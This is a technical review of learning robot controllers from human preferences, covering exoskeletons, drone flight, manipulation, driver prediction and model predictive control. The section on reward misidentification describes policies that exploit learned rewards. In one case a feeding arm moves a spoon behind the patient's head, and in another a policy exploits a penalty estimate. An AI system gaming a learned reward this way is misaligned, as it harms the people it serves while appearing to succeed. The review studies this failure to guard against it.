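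Later work makes the simulated wearer adapt to the device. *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning of Co-Adaptive Hip Exoskeleton Control* (2026) trains two policies together, one for a body with 304 muscles and one for the exoskeleton. The body's anatomy, gait and speed vary during training so that the exoskeleton's policy does not depend on one particular person. That policy receives only its own past commands and slightly delayed measurements of hip movement, which a real device can record without sensors on the muscles.

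In simulation, this controller reduced muscle energy use by 13.8% compared with walking without the device. Adding a reward term for mechanical power lowered the saving to 8.8%. The controller also consistently reduced the energy that real people used when walking with the device, although they had played no part in its training and it was not tuned to each person.

Simulation may be especially useful for people who can't spend hours testing settings. *Musculoskeletal Motion Imitation for Learning Joint-Agnostic Exoskeleton Controllers* (2026) applies one training method to the hip, knee and ankle, and includes simulated bodies with weakened muscles. For these bodies, the controllers learned to help the two legs differently, a pattern nobody had specified. In simulation, the assistance reduced energy use and made the gait more symmetrical, but real patients may respond differently. *Learning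 Hip Exoskeleton Control Policy via Predictive Neuromusculoskeletal Simulation* (2026) notes that comparatively few studies have put controllers trained on simulated people onto physical devices.

A detailed body model can still be wrong about how people react. Some simulations take the movements of a person walking without a device, add assistance and calculate how much work the muscles would save, assuming that the person keeps walking in the same way. *Why inverse simulations overestimate optimal ankle exoskeleton assistance* examines how this approach leads to recommendations for too much ankle torque. Training a simulated body to adapt removes the assumption, but the engineer must then choose the training objective. A body trained only to save energy will not reproduce the behavior of a wearer who uses more energy to be comfortable.

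In *Task-agnostic exoskeleton control via biological joint moment estimation*, Molinaro, Scherpereel and colleagues (2024) use a neural network to estimate the moments, or torques, that the wearer's own hips and knees are producing at each instant, rather than simulating the wearer in advance. The exoskeleton bases its assistance on these estimates, so it doesn't need to recognise whether the person is walking, lifting something or changing direction.

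*Task-agnostic exoskeleton control via biological joint moment estimation*, from Georgia Tech's EPIC Lab, reports that its controller handled more than 30 activities without calibration for individual users and saved energy in many of them. Molinaro's related work on a hip exoskeleton, *Estimating human joint moments unifies exoskeleton control and reduces user effort*, reports a typical error in the moment estimates of 0.142 newton-metres per kilogram across 35 conditions, or about 10 newton-metres for a 70-kilogram person. The estimates were accurate enough that users spent less energy walking with the device than without it, both on level ground and uphill.

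This network is a fitted function, but analytical models help produce its training data. Sensors cannot directly measure the moment inside a walking person's hip, so researchers calculate it from recorded movements and ground forces, using equations of motion for the limbs. Liu and colleagues object that the recordings require expensive motion-capture systems. Once trained, though, the network needs no tuning for a new user, while a preference search starts again with each person.

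A controller based on a simulated body or a moment estimate can provide useful assistance across many activities, but neither method shows whether a particular wearer would like that assistance earlier, later or weaker. Preference learning can help find this out. An engineer could build the controller with one of these methods and leave a few settings, such as timing and strength, to the wearer, who would then spend time only on choices that depend on personal preference.

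### Predicting another driver

When a robot shares a road with people, its model has to predict what they will do. *On the Utility of Model Learning in HRI* (Swamy, Schulz and colleagues, 2019) compared three ways for a robot car to learn to deal with a human driver. None used preferences, and the robot's own reward was fixed, so the comparison isolates the value of a model of the other person.

In their simulation, the robot car drives in the middle of three lanes, with slow trucks blocking the middle and right lanes ahead. A human driver approaches from behind. The robot does best if it moves into the left lane in front of the human, who will slow down to make room. If the robot doesn't predict that the human will slow down, it waits for the human to pass and loses time.

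The most structured method assumes a theory of mind, a set of assumptions about how another person makes decisions. Here, the robot assumes that the driver maximises a reward, which is a weighted sum of features such as progress along the road and distance from other cars. The robot learns the weights θ from recorded driving and then solves two nested problems:

$$u_H^*(u_R;\theta)=\arg\max_{u_H} R_H(u_H,u_R;\theta), \qquad u_R^*=\arg\max_{u_R} R_R\big(u_R,\,u_H^*(u_R;\theta)\big).$$

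The first equation predicts the driver's best response u_H to any robot plan u_R. The second gives the plan that maximizes the robot's reward R_R, given that response.

The black-box method replaces the first equation with a neural network that predicts the driver's movements from data, without assuming that the driver has goals. The model-free method makes no predictions about the driver and adjusts the robot's policy by trial and error.

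With a correct theory of mind, the robot could merge in front of the human before it had any data on how the two cars interact. It had learned only from a person driving alone, but its model assumed that the driver wanted to avoid collisions, which implied that the driver would make room. With roughly ten times as much data, the black-box method eventually performed about as well, but only when the researchers gave it examples from a robot that could already merge. The model-free method used several orders of magnitude more data and still did much worse.

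Without the special examples, the black-box method never learned to merge in front, even when the robot collected new data while driving. The robot predicted that the human would not react, so it waited. Because it waited, it never saw a human make room, so new data collected this way could only confirm the mistake.

The researchers then simulated drivers who did not behave as the theory of mind assumed. Some had blind spots, planned only one step ahead or panicked when another car came close behind. An aggressive driver tried to stay in front of the robot. The theory-of-mind method still did better at first in every case. With enough data, the black-box method caught up in most cases but did not overtake it.

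This success came partly from errors that cancelled out. The robot wrongly predicted that the aggressive driver would slow down, so it merged in front of them. With a correct prediction, merging would have looked like a bad choice because the robot could plan only a few steps ahead, but merging earned more reward over the whole drive. With a different planner or on a different road, the same wrong prediction could have led to a worse decision.

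All of these drivers were simulated, and Swamy and colleagues designed the task so that influencing the human would matter. In an earlier version, the robot approached from behind and tried to get the human to move aside. Most wrong predictions still led to the right plan, because they also had the human leaving the lane. How accurate a model of a person needs to be therefore depends on whether its errors would change what the robot does. The researchers suggest assuming a theory of mind while data are scarce and moving to a more flexible model as data accumulate.

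## Learning a reward for whole movements and training a policy on it

Tuning needs a controller with a few adjustable settings, and for many tasks no engineer can say what those settings should be. People can easily tell whether a robot has plated a slice of toast neatly, but it is hard to reduce neatness to six numbers. Researchers can instead learn a reward for whole movements from people's comparisons and train a policy on it. Most of this work builds on Christiano and colleagues' 2017 loop for simulated bodies, versions of which are now applied to drones and robot arms.

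### The training loop

Merk, Geles and colleagues, in *Learning Acrobatic Flight from Preferences*, taught a 220-gram drone to fly powerloops, which are full circles in a vertical plane. Their version of the loop has four steps:

1. The policy flies the drone in a simulator, and the algorithm records each flight, or rollout. Before there is a learned reward, the policy earns a bonus for reaching states unlike those it has already visited, so that the first clips differ enough to be worth comparing.
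2. The algorithm cuts the flights into clips 1.25 seconds long and shows them in pairs to a judge, who says which is better.
3. A neural network learns to predict the answers. It takes the drone's motion and the command at one instant, and its output is a reward for that instant.
4. Reinforcement learning adjusts the policy to earn more of the predicted reward. The loop then starts again with clips from the improved policy.

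A full run used 1,000 answers and 30 million simulated steps.

In the third step, the standard method minimises the cross-entropy loss:

$$\text{loss} = -\sum_{i}\Big[\,p_i \ln P(A_i \succ B_i) + (1-p_i)\ln\big(1-P(A_i \succ B_i)\big)\Big].$$

Here p_i is 1 if the judge preferred clip A in query i, 0 if the judge preferred clip B, and 0.5 for a tie. The probability P comes from the usual choice formula, with each clip's utility equal to the sum of its predicted rewards. Without ties, minimising this loss maximises the likelihood of the answers.

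Suppose the network gives clip A a total of 2 and clip B a total of 1. At c = 1, it predicts a 73% chance that the judge will choose A. The loss is 0.31 if the judge chooses A and 1.31 if the judge chooses B. If the judge chooses B, training lowers A's total and raises B's, and the gradient with respect to the totals is 2.7 times as large as when the judge chooses A.

The loss depends only on a clip's total reward, so it pushes equally on the reward of every step. If a 60-step clip loses a comparison because of a single jerk, the rewards of the other 59 steps are pushed down too. The network can distinguish the jerk from the smooth steps only after many comparisons in which smooth steps also appear in winning clips and jerks appear mostly in losing ones.

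### Why the algorithm trains several reward models

Many different rewards are compatible with a thousand answers, and a single network's output doesn't show which of its predictions are poorly constrained by those answers. Merk and colleagues therefore trained an ensemble of five networks. The networks' predictions should be close together where the answers constrain the reward tightly, and can differ more elsewhere.

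The algorithm can use this spread to choose its questions. Suppose the five networks score clip A above clip B by 2, 1.5, 2.5, −1 and −0.5. Three score A higher and two score B higher, so any clear answer will contradict at least two of them. If all five scored A higher by 2, the algorithm would probably learn little from the answer.

In the method that Merk and colleagues propose, called REC, the spread also replaces the noise in the choice formula:

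$$P(A \succ B) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu_A-\mu_B}{\sqrt{\sigma_A^2+\sigma_B^2}}\right).$$

For each clip, μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the predicted total reward, and Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. If clip A's mean is 1 higher than clip B's and both standard deviations are 1, the predicted chance that the judge chooses A is 76%. If both standard deviations are 3, the chance is 59%.

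The formula treats uncertainty in the networks' estimates as inconsistency in the judge. If the five networks agreed exactly, it would imply that the judge never makes a mistake. Merk and colleagues prevent this with a penalty that holds the average spread near a chosen value. They also assume that errors at successive steps are independent. For a clip of 60 steps with a spread of 0.05 at each, this gives a total spread of 0.39. But a network that overrates one step of a loop will probably overrate the next, and if the errors were perfectly correlated, the total spread would be 3.

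Finally, the policy receives a random bonus that tends to be larger where the networks disagree, which steers it towards movements the judge has not yet covered. Seeking out unfamiliar states is harmless in a simulator but could damage a physical robot. Before each refitting, the algorithm also tests the five networks on the newest answers and restarts the worst one from scratch, which helps keep their predictions from converging.

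### A program and a person judge the same drone

Merk and colleagues first used a simulated labeller that always preferred the clip with the higher score under a handwritten reward. This reward is higher when the drone moves along a target circle and lower when it leaves the circle's plane or its commands are jittery. The table gives the mean and standard deviation of the policies' scores under the handwritten reward across three training runs. It also includes a standard simulated walking task.

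| Training method | Drone | Walker |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten reward, no comparisons | 432 ± 191 | 931 ± 12 |
| Standard preference learning | 239 ± 158 | 719 ± 9 |
| With uncertainty in the choice formula | 281 ± 187 | 778 ± 66 |
| With the exploration bonus as well | 154 ± 174 | 829 ± 56 |
| With restarts as well (full REC) | 382 ± 81 | 815 ± 43 |

On the drone, REC reached 88.4% of the score of the policy trained directly on the handwritten reward, compared with 55.2% for the standard method. With three runs and scores that varied so widely, the difference could be due to chance. The exploration bonus raised the walker's score but nearly halved the drone's until the researchers added the restarts. Each figure is the best score reached during training, and identifying when that occurred requires the true reward, which a real user does not have.

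In a second experiment, a person replaced the program as labeller. The annotator compared 1,064 pairs of clips and could decide on 1,000 of them. Labelling and training together took 4 hours and 43 minutes. The version of the policy that the annotator chose flew continuous powerloops on the real drone without further training. The selected policies from the handwritten reward, the standard method and REC with the simulated labeller did the same, despite the large differences in the table. Human answers alone were also enough to teach a vertical figure of eight, for which nobody had written a reward.

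Excluding ties, the annotator agreed with the handwritten reward on 561 of 924 pairs, or 60.7%, where chance would give 50%. Merk and colleagues conclude that the handwritten reward misses qualities that people care about, such as smoothness and timing. This is plausible, but the annotator may also have been inconsistent. The algorithm deliberately includes pairs on which the networks disagree, and these are likely to be close. The handwritten reward also counts jitter in the commands, which is hard to see in a video. Showing some pairs twice would have helped separate these explanations, and asking more annotators would have shown how much people differ.

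Whatever the cause, the low agreement limits what researchers can conclude from simulated labellers. A method that does well with a simulated labeller has learned to reproduce a formula, but a person watching the same clips may judge them by a quite different rule.

### Asking about one quality at a time

People find it hard to choose between two clips when each is better in some way. In one, the robot may pick up toast with its gripper instead of the spatula, which is unhygienic, while in the other it uses the spatula but drops the toast. In *Freeform Preference Learning for Robotic Manipulation*, Torne, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) had people compare rollouts of a real robot arm separately on qualities such as speed, carefulness and hygiene. The researchers listed the qualities in advance for three of the four tasks. For the fourth, plating toast, the annotators wrote their own and used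 41 different labels.

The reward model is a vision-language model, a network trained on both images and text. It takes a video and the name of a quality and returns a score. The researchers fitted it with the cross-entropy loss, applied once for each quality. Because ordinary reinforcement learning needs too many trials on a real arm, they instead scored every recorded rollout on every quality and trained the policy to imitate all of them, good and bad, with the scores written into its instructions. The user can then ask for good behaviour by putting high scores in the instructions.

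People compared between 239 and 325 pairs of rollouts per task. For the toast task, they gave 1,477 separate answers on 295 pairs. The table gives success rates over 20 attempts per task.

| Training method | Setting a table | Plating toast | Folding shorts | Cube into bowl | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate qualities | 94% | 70% | 55% | 81% | 75% |
| Overall verdict, similar number of answers | 77% | 10% | 30% | 19% | 34% |
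| Overall verdict, same number of pairs | 64% | 0% | 25% | 43% | 33% |
| Imitation of demonstrations and successful rollouts | 65% | 30% | 25% | 29% | 37% |

The cube task favored the new method because the robot had to use whichever of three bowls the user wanted, and only a policy with separate scores for each bowl could receive that request. The method still has a large advantage without this task. Scoring separate qualities averages 73%, compared with 39% for the better of the two overall-verdict versions and 40% for imitation.

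Training on separate scores can also let a policy combine behaviours that never appear together in the recordings. In a simulated task, the recordings included fast and slow placements of a nut on a left peg, but only slow ones on a right peg. When asked for a fast placement on the right peg, the policy trained on separate scores needed about 253 steps, while policies trained on overall verdicts needed more than 390.

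Each answer took people less time than an overall verdict, because they could give several answers after viewing a pair once. Torne and colleagues report a speed-up of about 1.85 times per answer, so five answers about a pair would still take about 2.7 times as long as one overall verdict. The user also has to choose target scores that are high but still close to those of recorded rollouts, because the policy has no training examples with much higher scores.

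*MAPL* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2026) used a language model, GPT-5-mini, instead of people to judge the movements of a simulated four-legged robot. The model compared 500 pairs of rollouts separately on how well the robot kept to its commanded velocity, how stable it was and how smoothly it moved. It worked from numerical records of the motion, so it could judge quantities that a person could not see in a video.

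The researchers added the three learned scores, using weights they had set by hand, and rewarded the policy for each increase in the total score S:

$$r_t = S(s_t) - S(s_{t-1}).$$

Comparisons of equally long clips can't determine a constant added to every score, but any such constant cancels out of this reward. The reward ranks policies in the same order as the scores if the discount factor γ is below 1 and the episode never ends, because the discounted sum of the rewards is then 1 − γ times the discounted sum of the scores, minus the score of the starting state.

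Chen and colleagues trained five policies per method on each terrain (flat ground, hills, stairs and obstacles). On all four, policies trained on the learned reward matched or beat those trained on an expert's ten-term reward. In a further test, leaving out any one of the three qualities made performance much worse.

On 100 test pairs, the language model agreed with the corresponding part of the expert's reward 88% of the time for velocity, 76% for stability and 98% for smoothness. When it had to give one overall ranking, it agreed with the full reward only 63% of the time. These figures measure agreement with a formula, not whether people would like the gait. The engineer still writes much of the objective, for example by specifying in the prompts that the body should stay close to a given height and that stumbling should count heavily against a rollout. The weight on smoothness was 0.1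 on flat ground and hills but 0.25 on stairs and obstacles.

### Treating a takeover as a comparison

A person supervising a physical arm may have to step in before a clip is over. Mo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *OHP-RL*, had a human operator take control with a hand-held 3D mouse whenever the robot was about to go wrong. Each takeover counts as a comparison between the operator's action, a₊, and the action the policy had proposed, a₋. The algorithm does not fit a reward to these comparisons. It adjusts the policy's action a directly, by reducing

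$$\beta(s)\,\big(\lVert a-a_+\rVert-\lVert a-a_-\rVert\big).$$

This moves the policy towards the operator's action and away from the rejected one. The state-dependent factor β(s) lies between 0 and 1. Training makes it large where the operator's action still seems more valuable than the policy's own, so the operator has less influence as the policy improves.

The policy's main objective is still a task reward, which is 1 when a camera-based classifier detects success and 0 otherwise. With both objectives, the robot worked without help in 100% of attempts at pressing a bell, 70% at pushing a ball and 68% at moving a sandbag. The best results among five other methods were 100%, 46% and 66%. Without the reinforcement learning objective, success at pressing the bell, the easiest task, fell to 34%. The operator's preferences therefore helped the robot learn but could not replace the task reward.

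Mo and colleagues also tested less helpful takeovers, in which the operator moved the arm away from danger without guiding it towards the goal. Their method's success rate with the sandbag fell from 68% to 52%, while that of a rival method that relied more on imitating the operator fell from 66% to 30%. Learning from comparisons was more robust here because an action can be better than the one it replaced without being worth copying.

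### How much evidence comes from people

Few robot studies involve many human judges. Coroiu, Vogt and colleagues (*A Scoping Review and Experimental Study on Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, 2026) looked for studies of human–robot collaboration that used real participants and measured effects on both the person and the robot. They screened 199 records, and 20 met their criteria. They list ten pilot studies with fewer than 25 participants and five larger studies, whose participants did not represent the intended users. Only one study measured trust, and one measured how safe people felt.

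The review concludes that human feedback alone was not enough to train a good policy. Developers generally had to train the robot in simulation first, sometimes with answers from simulated labellers, and then used people's feedback to refine its behaviour. Simulated labellers are therefore useful for preparing a robot, even when they are a poor guide to what people want.

Coroiu and colleagues also ran an experiment on when to ask for feedback. In virtual reality, 44 people sorted crates while a robot moved around the workshop, and gave a thumbs-up or thumbs-down on whether it kept enough distance. The robot did not learn from the answers. For 21 participants, the question appeared after every third delivery, while the other 23 decided for themselves when to answer. The prompted group gave an average of 9.2 answers, compared with 5.2 in the other group, but 93% of the prompted answers were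 positive, compared with 78% of the others.

The answers people volunteered were a much better guide to how safe they later said they had felt than their answers to prompts. The prompts appeared just as the robot completed a delivery, which may have encouraged approval, and they could miss an earlier moment when the robot had come too close. All participants worked at the researchers' institute, so factory workers might respond differently. Still, a system that learns only from answers to questions the algorithm selects could miss some of the behaviour that bothers people most.

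### Accurate predictions and a spoon behind the head

A reward model can predict a judge's answers almost perfectly, yet a robot trained on it can still learn the wrong behaviour. *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (Tien, He and colleagues, 2022) demonstrated this with a simulated robot arm that feeds a patient with a spoon. In the main experiment, a program used a known reward to answer every query correctly, so human error cannot explain the result.

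The researchers first trained an expert policy on the true reward. They then recorded 324 rollouts, replacing anywhere from none to all of the expert's actions with random ones. Comparing every rollout with every other gave 52,326 pairs. In most rollouts, the spoon approached the mouth from in front of the face.

Let d be the spoon's position along this path, negative in front of the mouth and positive behind it. The true reward penalises distance from the mouth, which is −|d| along this line. In front of the face, −|d| and d are the same number:

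| Position of the spoon | True score, −\|d\| | Mistaken score, d |
|---|---|---|
| 20 cm in front of the mouth | −20 | −20 |
| 5 cm in front | −5 | −5 |
| At the mouth | 0 | 0 |
| 15 cm behind | −15 | 15 |

A network that has learned d instead of −|d| still ranks every pair among the first three positions correctly. Tien and colleagues found essentially this error in their network. It still predicted 97.6% of answers correctly on 1,770 new pairs of rollouts, because the researchers had produced them in the same way as the training rollouts.

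Reinforcement learning then trained a new policy to maximize the predicted reward, which led it to move the spoon past the mouth and behind the patient's head. The new policy earned 277 under the learned reward, compared with 124 for a policy trained on the true reward. Under the true reward, the new policy scored −27 and the other scored 129. The new policy fed the patient successfully in 60.3% of attempts, compared with 99.0% for the other.

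Optimizing the reward had thus led the policy to states that the test clips hardly covered, where the network's accuracy was unknown. This can happen with any learned reward, and low training error provably does not ensure low regret. The gap between prediction accuracy and task success was even larger in two other simulated tasks. A reward for reaching a target predicted 96.6% of answers, but the policy folded the arm and spun it, succeeding in only 10% of attempts. A reward for scratching a patient's itch predicted 92.8% of answers, but the policy succeeded in only 1.3% of attempts.

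An ensemble might not have detected the mistake with the spoon. Five networks trained on the same rollouts could all learn d and make closely matching predictions for the space behind the head.

### Wider data, fewer inputs and better questions

More data of the same kind reduced the problem in the feeding task but did not remove it. With 780, 7,140 and 52,326 pairs, the robot succeeded in 5.7%, 43.7% and 60.3% of attempts, and test accuracy was 89.1%, 96.0% and 97.6%. Enlarging the reward network also improved feeding with the largest dataset, and in one experiment the success rate reached 97.3%. The mistake is therefore avoidable, but test accuracy does not reliably show whether a model has avoided it. When Tien and colleagues added noise to the answers, some models with 99.5% accuracy on held-out data led to worse behaviour than others with 98.5%.

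Giving the reward model fewer inputs helped in some tasks. In the reaching task, the true reward ignores the arm's joint angles and speeds, and removing these inputs greatly improved the policy. This did not work for feeding because the main misleading input was the spoon's position relative to the mouth, which the reward needs. When the reward model could not observe the food, another necessary input, the robot brought the spoon to the mouth but spilled what was on it, and success fell to 4%.

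For the scratching task, the network already had low-level measurements from which it could have worked out whether the robot had just made a proper scratching motion, but even the largest dataset was not enough for it to learn this. The researchers had to add an input that showed it directly. Performance then improved drastically, but supplying such an input means writing part of the reward by hand again.

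Tien and colleagues tested whether repeating the loop would correct the mistake with the spoon, since a judge who sees it behind the patient's head will object. They took ten rollouts from the latest policy, compared them with the old ones and with each other, updated the reward and policy, and repeated this 50 times. The reward model still predicted answers well, but the policy still performed poorly. They also tried penalizing the policy for straying from the original rollouts, using another network to estimate how far it had strayed. The policy learned to exploit this estimate too, and the results got worse.

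In *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning*, Chen, Toyer and Shkurti (2024) had more success by choosing the questions more carefully. They built six small grid worlds with misleading clues. In some, the agent carries a glass of water that ripples when the agent moves and settles when it stops. Successful rollouts end with the agent standing at the goal, so a network may learn to reward calm water, which the agent can produce by standing still anywhere.

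The IMPEC method repeatedly picks the recorded rollout whose rank should reveal most about the reward. It then asks a judge to compare this rollout with others until it can place the rollout in a single ranking. A complete ranking makes good use of the judge's time, since ranking 16 rollouts by repeatedly halving the list takes at most 49 answers and labels all 120 possible pairs.

In a world with lava, IMPEC reached an average return of 17.7, compared with 8.7 for standard preference learning. Two methods that chose informative pairs without building a complete ranking reached 13.3 and 9.8. IMPEC did better mainly because it learned the misleading clue in fewer of its runs. However, each method had only five runs per task, and the researchers describe the statistical evidence as not particularly strong. Every method did badly in one of the six worlds.

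With the ranking, one wrong answer can also produce several wrong labels. Suppose a judge has ranked 15 rollouts and the next is better than all of them. If the judge wrongly places it below the middle one and answers the remaining comparisons correctly, it ends up just below the middle, and eight labels are wrong. Chen, Toyer and Shkurti kept the noise low and acknowledge that IMPEC may be sensitive to it. IMPEC also chooses only from existing rollouts. If none of them shows a spoon behind the patient's head, someone has to think to record one.

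### Ready-made reward models

Collecting hundreds of answers for every new task takes a lot of human effort, so researchers are also training general-purpose reward models that can judge videos of many robot tasks. One of these, RoboReward, rates a robot's progress from 1 to 5. *TrustRoboReward* (Wang, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) tested four vision-language models, including GPT-5-mini and Claude Opus 4.6, on both this kind of rating and direct comparisons of two videos. The comparisons matched human experts' rankings better than the ratings did, the same advantage people show when they compare clips instead of scoring them.

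A model's ratings and comparisons can also contradict each other. Wang and colleagues used a teacher model to label their training data both ways, and in 20.15% of pairs the lower-rated option won the direct comparison. They resolve this by trusting the comparisons and changing the ratings as little as possible. For example, if a video rated 4 loses to one rated 2, both ratings become 3.

This correction removes every such reversal from the training data, but it makes the ratings more accurate only if the comparisons are right. On new examples, the model trained on the corrected data gave ratings that agreed with its own comparisons 71.9% of the time, compared with 57.3% for a RoboReward model and 68.1% for GPT-5-mini, which had served as the teacher. An engineer using the new model would therefore still get a rating that conflicts with the comparison in more than a quarter of cases.

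A general-purpose model can also give the right rating for the wrong reason, as the feeding robot's reward did. Wang and colleagues try to prevent this by also training their model to judge answers to questions about what happens in each video, so that it has to recognise objects and actions. A model that rates recorded videos accurately may still misrate the unusual behaviour that a policy finds while searching for reward. A more direct test is to train a policy on the reward and examine how it behaves. In one such test, their model guided robot manipulation better than RoboReward.

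## Doing without a model of the machine

A choice between two clips carries at most one bit of information, so fifty answers carry at most fifty bits. Mistakes lower this limit. At a utility gap of 1 and c = 1, people pick the worse option 27% of the time. Each answer then gives at most 0.16 bits about which option is better, so fifty answers give about 8 bits. A walking robot's sensors supply data much faster. If the robot reads them 1,000 times a second and each reading adds one useful bit, it collects fifty bits in a twentieth of a second.

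People will also give the same answers about a brisk joint and a sluggish one if the controller gains make them move the same way, even though their motors need quite different torques. An algorithm can therefore learn how torque relates to motion only from sensor data, a simulator or equations.

People can, however, judge whether a movement looks physically possible. In *RENEW*, Bhamidipaty, Kochenderfer and Ramamoorthy (2026) trained a network to predict the next state of simple puzzles and mazes, using only answers about which of two moves was more realistic. They kept the usual choice formula but replaced a clip's reward with the logarithm of the probability the network gives to the move. If the network gives one move a probability of 20% and another 5%, the formula predicts that the first will be chosen 80% of the time.

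This took around a million answers to reach an error comparable to that from training on 1,000 observed moves. At four seconds each, they would take a person about 1,100 hours. The ratio of answers to moves varied, and in one sliding-tile puzzle the million answers gave a much more accurate model than the 1,000 moves.

Answers were more useful for repairing an existing model. In 10-by-10 mazes, 1,600 answers raised the share of correctly predicted moves from 87.6% to 97.2% when the questions were about places where the networks' predictions differed, and to 93.2% when they were about random places. A program gave all these answers by comparing each move with the true one. A person would notice a robot passing through a wall, but would probably miss a simulated joint with slightly too little friction.

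### Equations inside a walking robot's gait

In *Preference-Based Learning for User-Guided HZD Gait Generation on Bipedal Walking Robots*, Tucker, Csomay-Shanklin and colleagues (2020) combined preferences with equations on AMBER-3M, a two-legged robot about 1.4 metres tall. They designed its gaits with hybrid zero dynamics (HZD), which is "hybrid" because its equations describe both smooth motion and sudden changes. While a foot swings, the equations of motion relate torques to accelerations. When the foot lands, the joint speeds change almost instantly, and a separate equation, Δ, gives the state just after the impact.

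AMBER-3M has four motorised joints but more than four ways to move, so its motors cannot control every motion directly. The controller makes the four joints follow planned curves that depend on how far forward the hips have moved rather than on time. Once the joints are on their curves, the hip position determines all four angles, so the engineer has to analyse only the remaining motion, called the zero dynamics, which involves far fewer variables.

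A landing could knock the joints off their curves. To prevent this, the gait has to satisfy

$$\Delta(S \cap Z) \subset Z,$$

where S is the set of states in which the foot lands and Z is the set in which every joint is on its curve. If the robot is on the curves just before landing, it is still on them just after. An analysis of the simpler motion then holds for the whole robot, provided the equations are right.

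A computer searches for curves that use little energy while obeying these equations and the robot's physical limits. The real robot often walks badly when it follows these curves, because no set of equations matches it exactly. Experts therefore add requirements from experience and keep adjusting them. Tucker and colleagues used comparisons to choose five of these requirements: walking speed, step length, the height of the swinging foot, the point in the step at which that height applies, and the downward speed at landing.

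Their grid had 7,840 combinations, so picking one takes about 13 bits. The curves have 24 coefficients, which would take 240 bits to specify at ten bits each. The equations thus made the problem small enough to plausibly solve with a few dozen answers.

In each round, the computer generated two gaits and an operator tried both on a treadmill, disturbing the robot to see whether it kept walking. The operator judged the gaits first on whether the robot could walk at all, then on robustness, noise and appearance. These preferences carried some information about the machine, since a gait that worked was preferred to one that made the robot fall, but they could not show why a gait had failed.

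With rigid feet, the search took 30 rounds and tried 27 different gaits. The researchers then fitted feet with springs but kept the equations for rigid feet and the old controller gains. The robot could not walk with many of the early gaits, but after 50 rounds and 37 gaits the search had found stable walking. The top-rated gait first appeared in round 42. The operator had no energy reading, but a measure of energy use was 0.33 for this gait and 1.16 for the lowest-rated one.

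The team needed no simulator, but it generated every gait from equations of motion. Using preference comparisons, it found gaits that worked even when those equations left out the springs. The model still included the robot's links, joints and masses, so this is evidence that preferences can compensate for a moderate error in a model, but not that they can replace one. The paper doesn't compare the search with an expert tuning the same robot by hand, so it is unclear how much time the method saved.

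### Preferences in model predictive control

HZD uses the equations before the robot moves. Model predictive control (MPC) uses them continuously, in a loop:

1. Measure the current state.
2. Use the model to predict what different sequences of commands would do over the next few steps.
3. Find the sequence with the lowest cost that respects the machine's limits.
4. Apply only the first command, then start again.

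Preferences can set the cost in step 3, but step 2 still needs a model. Suppose a cart is 0.8 metres from its target and the model predicts that a command u will move it by u metres. Looking one step ahead, the controller minimises

$$q\,(0.8+u)^2 + u^2,$$

where q is the weight on reaching the target. It chooses u = −0.4 if q = 1 and u = −0.72 if q = 9. Now suppose the cart really moves twice as far as the model predicts. With q = 1 it lands exactly on the target, and with q = 9 it overshoots by 0.64 metres. A person who compares the two will choose q = 1, which hides the error in the model without correcting it.

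The error can still do harm when the cart must stay within a limit. If the cart has to stop at least 0.2 metres short of the target to avoid an obstacle, the controller with q = 1 predicts that it will stop 0.4 metres short and allows the command, and the cart hits the obstacle.

*Preference-based MPC calibration* (Zhu, Bemporad and Piga, 2020) used the GLISp algorithm to tune three controller settings for a chemical reactor and five for a car overtaking another. The settings included how often the controller recalculates, how far ahead it looks and how strongly it penalises changes in the commands. For each task, the first author made 49 comparisons among 50 simulated trials. On the reactor, the result was about as good as automatic tuning with a numerical objective, which the researchers had needed several attempts to write. They had failed to find a suitable objective for the car.

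The chosen car controller recalculated every 85 milliseconds, the shortest interval allowed, and its slowest calculation took 81 milliseconds, so a slightly slower computer would miss the deadline. The controller based its predictions on the same equations that moved the simulated car, so the trial did not test what happens when the model is badly wrong. Some settings can make the system unstable, which is easier to accept in a simulation than on a road. The researchers recommend stopping such a trial, and the person can then prefer whichever of two failed trials lasted longer.

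In *Learning the MPC objective function from human preferences*, Krupa, El Hasnaouy and colleagues (2025) learned the whole cost function from comparisons and kept the prediction model and limits. They tested this on a simulation of three masses joined by springs, with forces on the outer two. A program compared pairs of motions using a hidden cost, and the algorithm fitted 24 numbers to those comparisons. The table shows how well the resulting controllers did under the hidden cost.

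| Training pairs | Correct predictions on 500 test pairs | Average cost (1 = controller using the hidden cost) |
|---|---|---|
| None (random weights) | 82.6% | 1.83 |
| 20 | 92.0% | 1.36 |
| 60 | 94.8% | 1.11 |
| 100 | 95.0% | 1.23 |
| 400 | 99.4% | 1.04 |
| 1,000 | 99.8% | 1.01 |

For each training set size, the researchers fitted 20 cost functions and kept the one that did best on the 500 test pairs. A person would have to label those pairs too, so the result for 20 training pairs used 520 labels.

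In a second test, the program preferred motions that settled quickly, a preference that the fitted type of cost function cannot express exactly. With 1,000 pairs, the median settling time fell from 10 steps to 8, but the average peak force rose from 0.52 to 2.38. With 20 pairs, settling took 16 steps, longer than with random weights. In both tests the controller had the exact equations of motion for the masses, so all of its errors came from the learned cost.

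### Learning the machine from data

If the machine's equations are unknown, an algorithm can fit a model to recordings of the machine. *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning Using Learned Dynamics Models* (Liu, Datta and colleagues, 2023) trains a network on such recordings to predict how a command will change the current state. A planner tries many command sequences in this network, keeps those with the highest learned reward and generates similar ones. The person compares some of the predicted motions, so the robot doesn't have to perform them for the queries.

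In a simulated maze, Liu and colleagues' method succeeded every time after 60 answers and 30 training rollouts. PEBBLE, which has no model of the machine, needed 200 rollouts with the same number of answers. But Liu and colleagues had already used 1,000 rollouts to learn the maze's dynamics, while PEBBLE used 150 for its initial exploration. In total, their method used 1,030 rollouts and PEBBLE used 350.

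Learning a model saves rollouts if many people use the same machine. If both methods could reuse their preparation for each new user, each method would need 1,150 rollouts in total for five users, and the new method would need fewer than the other for more users. In a task where a robot arm scratches an itch, the new method did better with 8 training rollouts than PEBBLE did with 100, but its preparation took 2,500 rollouts and PEBBLE's took 150. The labeller in these tests was a program that made no mistakes and skipped close cases.

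Imagined motions can also be physically impossible. In an example from Bhamidipaty and colleagues, one imagined route through a maze reaches the goal in three steps by passing through a wall, while another takes seven steps around it. A person asked which route better achieves the task may prefer the impossible one, even though they would choose the other if asked which is more realistic. If they prefer the impossible route, the learned reward encourages the planner to exploit the model's mistake.

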